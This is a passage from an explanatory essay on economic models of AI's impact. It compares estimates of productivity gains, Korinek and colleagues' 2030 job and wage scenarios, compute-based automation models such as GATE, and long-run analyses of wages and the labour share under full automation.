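The most obvious assumption about capabilities is the share of work exposed to AI. The estimates of 20 and 60 per cent both draw on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings from early 2023. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel counted what GPT-4 could do with additional software built around it. Much of the gap therefore comes from how much each estimate allows for tools that developers had yet to build.

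The share of tasks worth automating depends on the kind of AI as well as its cost. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, in which a company had to pay for a system fitted to its own task. A small bakery, for example, could train a vision system to spot spoiled ingredients, but it would not save enough on wages to cover the cost. A general model that can do the job without special training changes that calculation, and it is more capable as well as cheaper.

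The 27 per cent saving comes from early experiments in which people worked with AI's help. The saving could be far larger if AI did the whole task alone. Raising it to 90 per cent and leaving Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged increases the gain from 0.66 to 2.2 per cent. Of those inputs, only labour's share of the cost has little to do with what AI can do.

Two other forecasts build on similar ratings of exposure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's framework in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Karger and colleagues report the forecast gain in productivity and output as 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

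About 40 per cent of the fifty-year gain thus comes in the first ten years, and in the long run AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. The gain levels off because companies run out of exposed work to automate. The projection therefore assumes a capability ceiling, which is based on ratings from the early 2020s and applied through 2075.

The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Its model treats each industry separately and includes the Baumol effect, in which industries that AI barely affects slow overall growth. The OECD also estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per worker in countries with high exposure. Output per worker usually rises by more than TFP because companies also buy more equipment, so comparing this range directly with Acemoglu's TFP estimate of 0.07 points exaggerates the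 disagreement.

### Erdil's objection

Erdil accepts Acemoglu's arithmetic but disagrees with its assumption about the technology. Erdil considers the result a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models). But Erdil expects that over ten years AI will also become able to do many tasks that it cannot do at all today, and that most of the economic gain will come from those. In Erdil's view, extrapolation works well for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but it counts the gain from all other tasks as zero.

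The objection is strong against any ten-year estimate that fixes the exposed share at the start, but it does less to explain why Acemoglu's number is small. If the exposed share rose to 100 per cent and the other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be 3.3 per cent over ten years, or about a third of a point a year. If companies also found every task worth automating, it would reach 14.4 per cent. To come close to transforming the economy, AI has to do more tasks and do them at a small fraction of what people cost.

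The formula is an approximation for small changes and stops working for large ones. Erdil's version of Acemoglu's calculation gives 0.8 per cent, partly because Erdil rounds the inputs and partly because a 15 per cent fall in costs lets the same money buy 17.6 per cent more. The gap between the fall in costs and the rise in output is minor here. But if AI cut 90 per cent of the labour cost of every task, total costs would fall by 48 per cent, while the same money would buy 93 per cent more output. Extreme inputs therefore give a figure that is too low, unless there is still essential work that AI cannot do.

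### The reply from slow adoption and hard tasks

Acemoglu's defenders can point out that a ten-year forecast depends on what companies do within those ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The analysis, mostly completed in June 2026, also found that AI's effects on productivity appeared small and that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably had causes older than generative AI.

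Slow adoption supports low projections for the next few years. It is weaker support for a low projection to 2075, because it delays gains without reducing them. It also affects only the share of exposed work that companies automate, so it doesn't justify assuming that the exposed share stays at 20 per cent.

Acemoglu's argument about hard tasks directly concerns what AI can do. He thinks even 0.66 per cent is probably too high, because the experiments behind the cost saving covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects AI to save much less on hard tasks such as working out the cause of a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and may never be certain. If a quarter of the affected tasks are hard and AI saves a quarter as much on them, the total falls to 0.54 per cent, close to Acemoglu's own adjusted figure of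 0.53.

AI has progressed faster on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which partly supports Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. But many tasks that look hard to a person, such as proving a theorem, turned out to be easy in his sense. The argument therefore depends on how much paid work has no checkable result, and none of these estimates measures that.

### Forecasting when the past is a poor guide

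A BLS projection and a TFP estimate share a weakness because each applies a relationship from past data to a period when AI may change it. Economists call one version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated under one policy can break down under another. Yong Suk Lee argues that machine-learning researchers should help forecast work because they study the same problem, which they call *distribution shift*, in which a model is used on data unlike its training data.

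Lee would split the forecast into separate targets, such as what AI can do, who adopts it, how workflows change and what happens to employment and wages. Some of these forecasts can be checked within a year or two, before anyone can judge the wage forecast. Forecasters would compete using the same data, and organisers would score them repeatedly as results came in, using a rule such as the Brier score. BLS already issues new projections every year, so it could supply many of the forecasts.

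A harder problem is that AI adoption and employment affect each other. Suppose a shortage of billing clerks raises their wages and leads hospitals to buy AI to do the billing. In the data, more AI would then go with higher pay, and a program trained on those data would predict that buying AI raises clerks' wages. Lee wants models that represent why firms adopt AI, instead of treating adoption as something that happens to them.

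One method Lee recommends, *conformal prediction*, builds a margin of error from a forecaster's past mistakes. If 90 of the last 100 forecasts for occupations missed by 12 percentage points or less, the next forecast gets a margin of 12 points either way, which is meant to cover the actual result nine times in ten. The guarantee holds only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. BLS's forecast for photographic process workers missed by 43 points, and a margin based on ordinary occupations would not have covered that. Newer versions allow for some change in conditions, but they still rely on past errors.

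Lee also considers the view that forecasts are unnecessary because markets will adjust. He responds that firms deciding whether to buy AI and workers deciding whether to retrain already act on forecasts, often poor ones. He adds that a 10 per cent chance of a sharp contraction in an occupation can matter more to policy than a small change in its average. BLS publishes a single figure for each occupation, which doesn't show that chance.

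## How do jobs and wages differ between a modest and an extreme scenario?

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues ran the same model of the US economy with modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI, in scenarios that run to the start of 2030. Unemployment ends at 3.9 per cent in the modest scenario and 11.9 per cent in the extreme one. The equations are the same in each scenario, so the whole difference comes from the inputs.

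### Five assumptions about AI

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62.4 per cent of the total. Everyone else, from builders to cleaners, belongs to the other group, and in this model AI never does any of their work. Five assumptions describe what AI does to cognitive work:

- *m* is the share of all the economy's work that AI could do or speed up.
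- *d* is adoption within that share.
- *a* is the gain each time they use it. It is a logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 makes the work e^0.45, or 1.57, times as productive.
- The automation share is the part of AI use that is automation instead of augmentation.
- The reinstatement ratio is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.

| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
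|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per use (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Net loss of human work | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |

The last row is calculated from the others. In the substantial scenario, AI automates three-quarters of the 12 per cent of work it is used for, or 9 per cent of all work, and new tasks replace a quarter of that. People use AI for 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of human work is 27 times as large, because AI also works alone more often and creates no new tasks.

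Some of these numbers are based on data. About half of conversations in Anthropic's Claude app look like automation, as does about three-quarters of Claude's use through other companies' software. The extreme scenario's 90 per cent represents a world in which most people hand tasks to agents. For new tasks, Korinek and colleagues draw on a study of the United States by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. A rate of zero would be unlike either period. The gains per use start between 0.30 and 0.45 in mid-2026, in line with field trials. An estimate from conversations with Claude was far higher, at 1.6, which would make the work about five times as fast.

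### Why complementary tasks limit the gain

Cheaper cognitive work raises output by less than its price suggests, because one task is often of little use without others. An architect's drawings, for example, need builders to turn them into a house. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily people switch towards whatever has become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so if the price of a task halves relative to everything else, people use only about 41 per cent more of it. Spending on the task therefore falls by 29 per cent, and the money goes to tasks that have not become cheaper.

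This puts a limit on what any amount of improvement can achieve. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30 per cent of human work. Human work accounts for 60 per cent of the economy's costs, so AI touches 18 per cent of the total. If *c* is the cost of a task with AI as a fraction of its old cost, the model's formula for the productivity gain comes to

TFP gain = 1 / (1 − 0.18 × (1 − √*c*))² − 1

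A gain of 0.80 per use cuts the cost to 45 per cent of what it was, and the formula gives a TFP gain of 13 per cent. If AI did the same work at no cost, *c* would be zero and the gain would be 49 per cent, the most that progress on those tasks could produce. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, the gain would be about 156 per cent.

The limit depends on the elasticity. At 1 or above, the gain would have no upper bound as costs fell towards zero. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that their own value goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. The choice of elasticity matters less for results up to 2030, where a value of 1 would raise the extreme scenario's 13 per cent to about 15.5 per cent. It would matter much more later, if AI became nearly free.

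Faster research adds almost nothing in any scenario. The model gives research the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a richer economy spends more on it, but new ideas take decades to build up. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because better ideas don't lead to better AI in the model. Anthropic's guide says that the extreme scenario would probably need AI that improves itself. Self-improvement is therefore already included in the assumed values of *m* and *a*, so the model can't be used to judge how likely it is.

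### How displaced workers look for jobs

If workers could change occupation instantly, AI would move people from cognitive jobs to other jobs without raising unemployment, and everyone would end up earning the same wage. In the model, three mechanisms prevent this each month.

Wages for cognitive work adjust slowly, each year closing half of the gap between their current level and the level at which employers would keep everyone. Employers who need fewer people at the current wage first stop replacing those who quit, then lay off any remaining surplus workers.

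Displaced workers also search less effectively outside their own group. In ordinary times, an hour spent looking for work in the other group is 17 per cent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. This figure comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, in which about 19 per cent of cognitive workers who found a job moved to the other group, and 11 per cent of other workers who found one moved into cognitive work. These shares correspond to odds of 0.23 and 0.12, whose geometric mean is 0.17. The modest scenario keeps this value, while the substantial and extreme scenarios lower it to 8 and 4 per cent. Korinek and colleagues justify the lower values partly by noting that only 10 per cent of managers and professionals switch groups, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office workers. They also expect switching to be harder when a large part of a group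 tries at once.

Finally, employers in growing occupations take time to recruit. Each month they advertise 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the extra jobs they need to fill, depending on the scenario. This assumption works in the opposite direction to the others, because employers recruit fastest in the extreme scenario.

Anthropic's guide illustrates how workers move between types of work, with figures that match the substantial scenario. Of every 1,000 workers, 622 do cognitive work in 2026. By 2030, 25 of those 622 have lost their cognitive jobs, of whom 18 have moved to non-cognitive work and 7 still need to move.

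### Jobs, wages and income in 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
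| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

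In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years. This is close to Acemoglu's low estimate, and the effect would not be noticeable in the unemployment figures. The substantial scenario is nearer to estimates such as Aghion and Bunel's. Its growth rate of 5.4 per cent would exceed the 4.7 per cent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

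In the extreme scenario, GDP rises much more than the 13 per cent gain in productivity. Most of the additional increase comes from investment, because higher returns lead companies to build more, and the capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Cognitive workers earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026. Other workers' wages rise by a third because their work has become scarce relative to everything AI helps to produce. Construction workers, for example, benefit if faster designs and permits allow more projects to go ahead.

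Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, although the economy is a third larger. Workers start with 60 cents of every dollar of income. AI takes over 27 per cent of the work behind those 60 cents, worth 16.2 cents at the old prices. Machines do that work for less than half the cost, so spending on it falls to about 10.9 cents. That money goes to capital, raising its share from 40 cents to 50.9. Demand for equipment also raises the price of renting capital by about 16 per cent, which brings capital's share to almost 55 cents and leaves workers with about 45. The economy now produces $1.32 for every dollar it would have produced without AI, and 45 per cent of $1.32 is about 60 cents.

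Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The total pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 per cent, because employment in them falls by 21.5 per cent and wages by 11.5 per cent. Other workers gain almost as much in total as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the cognitive workers' income.

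### How much depends on things other than AI

The level total depends on these particular inputs, including how easily the economy can add capital. In the main results, the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the stock growing by only 1 per cent, the average wage ended 9.2 per cent below its path without AI. When they assumed that investors would supply any amount of capital at the old price, it ended 30.1 per cent above that path. The AI is the same in both runs, so even a perfect forecast of capabilities and adoption would not be enough to determine whether the average worker gains or loses.

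How fast wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs. If their wages fall at once to the level at which there is work for everyone, the drop is 42.2 per cent and 2.6 per cent of them are unemployed. If wages take about seven years to close half the gap to that level, they end 2.8 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues chose one year for closing half the gap, a compromise between evidence that employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and evidence that people who change jobs often accept much less.

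The worst case for workers as a whole is in a footnote. It combines the substantial scenario's capability, adoption and gain per use with the extreme scenario's automation share, slow job search and absence of new tasks. It also assumes that the capital stock responds little. GDP is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP without AI, or about 7 per cent of what workers would have earned. This shows that AI that automates much of the work but brings only a small gain per use can leave workers worse off than AI that makes the economy much richer. None of the three named scenarios contains such a loss. In all three, more capable AI comes with more disruption, so a reader who looked only at them could conclude that workers have little to fear from moderately capable AI.

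Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. In the model, they must shrink whenever AI automates more tasks than it creates. BLS, by contrast, expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow. The model cannot represent growth in a single occupation because it treats all cognitive workers as interchangeable. It also leaves out any fall in spending when people lose their jobs, and assumes that workers who move to the other group immediately earn its full wage. In practice, displaced workers who change occupation usually take a pay cut, so the model probably understates their losses.

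### One ceiling, three speeds

In all three scenarios, *m* follows a logistic curve towards the same ceiling of 62.4 per cent, which is all cognitive work. Adoption also heads for the same ceiling, 100 per cent. Korinek and colleagues start every curve at their estimate for mid-2026, when *m* was 14 per cent, and choose the growth rate that takes it to the assumed value three and a half years later:

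*k* = (1/3.5) × ln[ ((*M* − *m*₂₀₂₆) / *m*₂₀₂₆) × (*m*₂₀₃₀ / (*M* − *m*₂₀₃₀)) ]

Here *M* is the ceiling. For the substantial scenario, the first fraction is 48.4/14, or 3.46, and the second is 30/32.4, or 0.93. Their product is 3.20, its natural logarithm is 1.16, and dividing by 3.5 gives a growth rate of 0.33 a year. The same calculation gives 0.14 for the modest scenario and 0.75 for the extreme one.

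Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but extending the curves shows what the growth rates imply.

| Scenario | Growth rate of *m* | Year AI could affect half of cognitive work | Year it could affect 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.14 | 2035 | 2056 |
| Substantial | 0.33 | 2030 | 2039 |
| Extreme | 0.75 | 2028 | 2032 |

The modest scenario therefore describes a slow climb to a high ceiling. None of the three scenarios describes AI that stops improving early. If the ceiling were 25 per cent of all work and *m* still rose from 14 per cent in mid-2026 to 20 per cent in 2030, the growth rate would be 0.33 instead of 0.14, and *m* at the start of 2028 would be 16.9 per cent instead of 16.4. By 2040, *m* would be 25 per cent under the low ceiling and 41 per cent under the high one. The results for 2030 would be almost identical, so they would be of little use for predicting which level the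 US would reach ten years later.

The scenarios look much alike at first. At the start of 2028, people use AI for about 2 per cent of all work in the modest scenario and 7 per cent in the extreme one. By the start of 2030, the figures are 4 and 30 per cent. GDP and unemployment also diverge almost entirely after 2027.

Korinek and colleagues took the three values of *m* for 2030 from the low end, the middle and near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. So even in the extreme scenario, AI's reach in 2030 is one that generous raters already thought possible in 2023, if developers built the necessary tools. This supports the reviewers who thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data.

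The 62.4 per cent ceiling is a rough figure. It is the share of people employed in cognitive occupations, so it includes every task in those jobs, even physical ones. Anthropic's guide suggests that displaced coders might become electricians or nurses, but the technical paper puts health professionals in the cognitive group, and official US statistics class registered nurses as health professionals. The ceiling therefore counts bathing a patient as work that AI could eventually do, but leaves out a builder's paperwork. The model also weights tasks by wages, and cognitive jobs pay more on average, so a ceiling measured by pay would be higher.

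The model's main omission is robots. It treats 37.6 per cent of work as permanently beyond AI's reach, and most of the gains for workers depend on that assumption, including the 33.6 per cent rise in other workers' wages and the jobs for people who leave offices. This is a reasonable simplification until 2030 because robots lag far behind people in manual skill. Korinek and colleagues give robotics as their main reason for not looking beyond that date. Over a longer period, the occupations that take in displaced workers might also be automated, and these results don't show what would happen to wages then.

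### When nobody knows how much computing is needed

Korinek and colleagues choose the share of work that AI can do, whereas *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, derives it from computing power. It models the world economy as a loop in which investment pays for chips and research, allowing developers to train more capable AI. That AI automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

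Their measure of computing power is *effective compute*, which counts each operation as two if better algorithms have halved the number needed. Letting a trained model work longer on a problem also counts towards it, up to a limit. The share of tasks automated then depends on the logarithm of effective compute:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *T* − log *C*₀)

*C* is the effective compute behind the best AI, *T* is the amount needed to automate everything, and *C*₀ is the point at which automation starts to rise above its initial 10 per cent. Between *C*₀ and *T*, automation rises with the logarithm of *C*, so every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By default, *C*₀ lies 55 per cent of the way from *T* back to that amount on a logarithmic scale.

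*T* is highly uncertain. The default is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and users can choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a hundred-million-fold range. The default and the range come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. The table applies the formula to the default and both ends of the range.

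| Compute needed to automate everything (*T*) | Automated at 10³⁰ operations | At 10³³ | At 10³⁶ | Most that labour input could grow at 10³³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 33% | 100% | 100% | No limit |
| 3 × 10³⁶ (default) | 10% | 47% | 92% | 5 times |
| 10⁴¹ | 10% | 14% | 47% | 1.5 times |

The last column shows how far automation could raise the economy's total supply of labour, human and artificial, if unlimited AI workers did every automated task and all displaced people moved at once to the remaining ones. *GATE* also treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of about 0.6, so the tasks that still need people limit how much the automated ones can add. With 14 per cent of tasks automated, the labour supply could grow only to 1.5 times what it was without automation. With 47 per cent, it could reach five times. With all tasks automated, only the supply of chips and power would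 limit it. Two people who agree exactly on how fast computing will grow can therefore expect very different economies because they disagree about *T*.

*GATE* is much weaker as a forecast of when this will happen, because it calculates what a benevolent planner with perfect foresight would invest. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, because whoever automates the work could capture global pay of around $50 trillion a year. Companies were actually committing hundreds of billions. According to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, *GATE*'s default settings imply world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. The world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent a year, and nothing at the end of 2026 points to a jump of that size.

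Users can also make the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner then considers paths on which automation levels off below 100 per cent, and invests more cautiously. Even so, over a fifth of output goes into AI, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. But the true path always reaches full automation, because Erdil and colleagues wanted to study the transition to AGI.

*GATE* also cannot show who gains and who loses, because it has no wages, no new tasks and no distinction between manual and mental work. In the model, displaced workers either find another task immediately or never work again. The paper lists these limits and notes that it leaves out data as an input, an omission that matters most for physical work. Korinek and colleagues say much more about workers up to 2030, but they have to assume the growth in capability that *GATE* is meant to explain.

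### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues write that none of the three scenarios can yet be ruled out. There is a good case for not assigning them probabilities, because there is no past record from which to calculate them, and people would repeat a published figure of, say, 10 per cent for the extreme scenario much more widely than the reasoning behind it. Anyone who has a view can enter it in the online version of the model and see the results.

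The scenarios are harder to use for decisions without probabilities. A finance ministry would prepare differently for 11.9 per cent unemployment if the chance were one in three than if it were one in a hundred. Readers will also assume their own odds, and many will treat the middle scenario as the most likely. Korinek and colleagues make this easier by reporting that a survey of the US public implies outcomes close to that scenario. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, which is a judgment about its probability, but nobody gave a number.

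Anthropic credits the model to its economics team. The company benefits when investors and customers believe that AI will transform office work, so its economists have an incentive to set the range of estimates high. The paper carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, and they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Still, there are reasons to take the work seriously. Korinek and colleagues publish every equation and input. Outside economists commented on a draft, including Acemoglu, whose own estimate is close to the modest scenario, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several modeling choices also make the estimated effects smaller, such as the low starting value of *m* and the weak link between AI and research. All three scenarios assume that the ceiling includes all cognitive work and that AI never reaches a large group of jobs.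 The affiliation matters most for shared assumptions like these, because comparing the scenarios cannot reveal a bias in them.

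## What work would be left if AI could do everything people can?

In all three scenarios for 2030, AI never reaches a large group of jobs. Even if AI and robots could eventually do every task people can, people might still have work. Economists who have modelled such an economy disagree mostly about how much that work would pay.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

People often confuse three outcomes of full automation. Jobs disappear when employers will not hire people at any wage those people would accept. Wages fall when an hour of work buys less than it used to. The labour share falls when workers receive a smaller part of national income, which can happen even while their wages rise.

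Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, shows how with a simple formula. If *M* is the work of machines and *L* the work of people, then

output = (√*M* + √*L*)²

Machines here could produce everything without people, but machines and people still make each other a little more productive. With one unit of labour (*L*), raising the number of machines (*M*) from 1 to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and the wage from 2 to 11, while the labour share falls from 50 per cent to 9. If machines and people were perfect substitutes, output would be *M* + *L*, and the wage would stay at 1 however many machines there were. Trammell concludes that full automation raises output and cuts the labour share in almost any model, but that it could raise or lower wages.

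These formulas cannot show jobs disappearing, because they assume that pay adjusts until everyone who wants work has it. Matthew Barnett similarly argued in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025) that anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay, so what matters is whether the pay is enough to live on.

### Tasks in order of difficulty

Anton Korinek, first author of the 2030 scenarios, had earlier modeled the longer run with Donghyun Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs for each one. Walking over rough ground takes far more computing than adding up a column of figures, as in Moravec's paradox. In their model, new jobs do not lengthen the list, because they only recombine old tasks. Someone who writes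 instructions for an AI, for example, decides what result to aim for, drafts some text, reads the output and judges it, all of which people did long before AI.

At any date, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, *I*, and only people can do the rest. This threshold rises exponentially as technology improves, at a rate *g*. The share of tasks left to people then depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Korinek and Suh compare two assumptions:

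- **No upper bound.** The share left to people is *I*^(−*λ*). It shrinks at a steady rate, *λg* a year, and never reaches zero. A small *λ* means a thick tail, with many very complex tasks.
- **An upper bound.** The share left to people is (1 − log *I* / log *I*ₘₐₓ)^*β*, where *I*ₘₐₓ is the complexity of the hardest task people can do. It reaches zero when the threshold gets there. With *β* at 1, as in their simulations, it falls in a straight line.

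They start with machines already doing about 61 per cent of tasks, because machines took over much of the lifting, weaving and arithmetic long ago. The first and last columns of figures below follow two of their scenarios, and the middle column is an extra case with a more distant bound.

| Years from the start | Left to people: no bound, shrinking 1% a year | Left to people: bound reached after 100 years | Left to people: bound reached after 20 years |
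|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 37.2% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 35.5% | 35.3% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 32.1% | 31.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 23.8% | 19.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |

Without a bound, output and wages in the simulation grow forever, at about the rate rich countries have seen for a century. If AI reaches a bound after 20 years, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, but wages collapse. Twenty years is the upper end of the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

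### Why wages can collapse early

In the 20-year scenario, wages collapse before machines can do everything. Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Where machines are plentiful, automating another task raises output and makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, so their labour becomes less scarce.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an economy with ten units of machinery per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value in their simulations. Output and wages are multiples of their levels without automation.

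| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Everyone has a job in every row of the table. The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks and falls back to its starting level at 91 per cent, although people are still essential for the other 9 per cent. By then so few tasks need people that some workers do the same tasks as machines, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of machinery.

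Investment has the opposite effect. With 50 units of machinery per worker instead of 10, the wage at 90 per cent would be 14.6 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. On their numbers, in the case without an upper bound, the stock of capital eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, wages grow twice as fast as the share shrinks. Between 9 and 18 per cent, faster automation slows wage growth. Above 18 per cent, a rate at which the share halves about every four years, wages collapse even though some tasks always need people. If capital grew more slowly, a slower pace of automation would be enough to make wages collapse.

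The middle range shows again that wages and the labour share can part company. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 12 per cent a year, wages grow by 12 per cent and output by 18, so the labour share must fall towards zero. (Korinek and Suh's own summary of this case has it rising to one, which their growth rates rule out.)

A collapse in wages would not necessarily be permanent. In one simulation, AI automates many tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

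An endless supply of hard tasks is not enough to protect wages either. When Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, and give it 10 per cent of income, wages in the scenario without a bound peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, labour is worth no more than machinery. Automating research pushes wages up, because faster technical progress raises the return to everything, including labour. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but leave it to others to combine them in one model.

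Trammell objects to how low wages go in these simulations. Korinek and Suh assume that once machines can do a task, one unit of machinery does as much of it as one unit of labour. Economic theory doesn't determine that ratio, and a different one would give a different wage after full automation. Their result that pay stops keeping up with output is therefore more robust than their estimate of how far wages fall.

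### Looking for the upper bound

For the first 20 years of the table of shares, the case without a bound and the case with a bound after 100 years differ by less than one percentage point, and nobody can measure the share of tasks that accurately. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure it for the United States by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By their estimate, the share left to people in private business was 67 per cent in 1950, 45 per cent in 1975, 28 per cent in 2000 and 19 per cent in 2023.

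A share that shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year for ever comes within about one point of all four figures, and a share that reaches zero in 2150 (with *β* at about 2.8) comes within about two. A chatbot's estimate of how much work machines did in 1975 could easily be wrong by more than that, and Jones and Tonetti themselves tested what would follow if the true pace of automation were half as fast.

Their simulations of the future illustrate the difficulty. In the first, people always keep a few per cent of tasks. In the second, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and in the third, machines eventually do everything. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks the same in all three for the next 75 years, but capital's share of income eventually settles at zero, about 36 per cent and 100 per cent, respectively. If machines everywhere improved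 as fast as they have in the computer industry, the three simulations would diverge within a few decades.

The best evidence for a bound on the complexity of the tasks people can do comes from biology rather than economic data. A finite brain does everything people do, so those tasks cannot be infinitely complex. Korinek and Suh give this as their reason for taking the bounded case seriously. The argument does not establish how far away the bound is, or whether people would want machines to do everything below it.

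### Weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think human work will stay valuable for a long time because production is limited by its least productive step. Computers can invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, almost instantly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert, as Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than in the models above. If machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

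(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

where *s* is those tasks' share of the economy and *σ* is the elasticity. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would add less than 1 per cent to output. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, the gain is a little under 20 per cent. It would be 50 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5.

The formula assumes that nothing else changed, so the people and equipment that used to do the cognitive work sit idle. If they moved into the remaining two-thirds of the economy and were equally productive there, output would rise by about 78 per cent. That is still far from infinite, so the weak links do hold output back, but much less than the first figure suggests.

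For workers, the argument depends on machines being unable to do some tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers would eventually receive almost all of national income if people permanently kept even a few per cent of tasks, because everything machines produced would be nearly free. Once AI can do everything, workers lose that protection, and weak links only explain why the change took so long. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu add in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that when tasks depend on each other, the last ones to be automated are worth far more than the earlier ones. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to automate the tasks that protect workers.

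How long the protection lasts depends on how quickly automation advances. When Jones and Tonetti assume that all machines improve like computers, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor also accepts that bottlenecks exist but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

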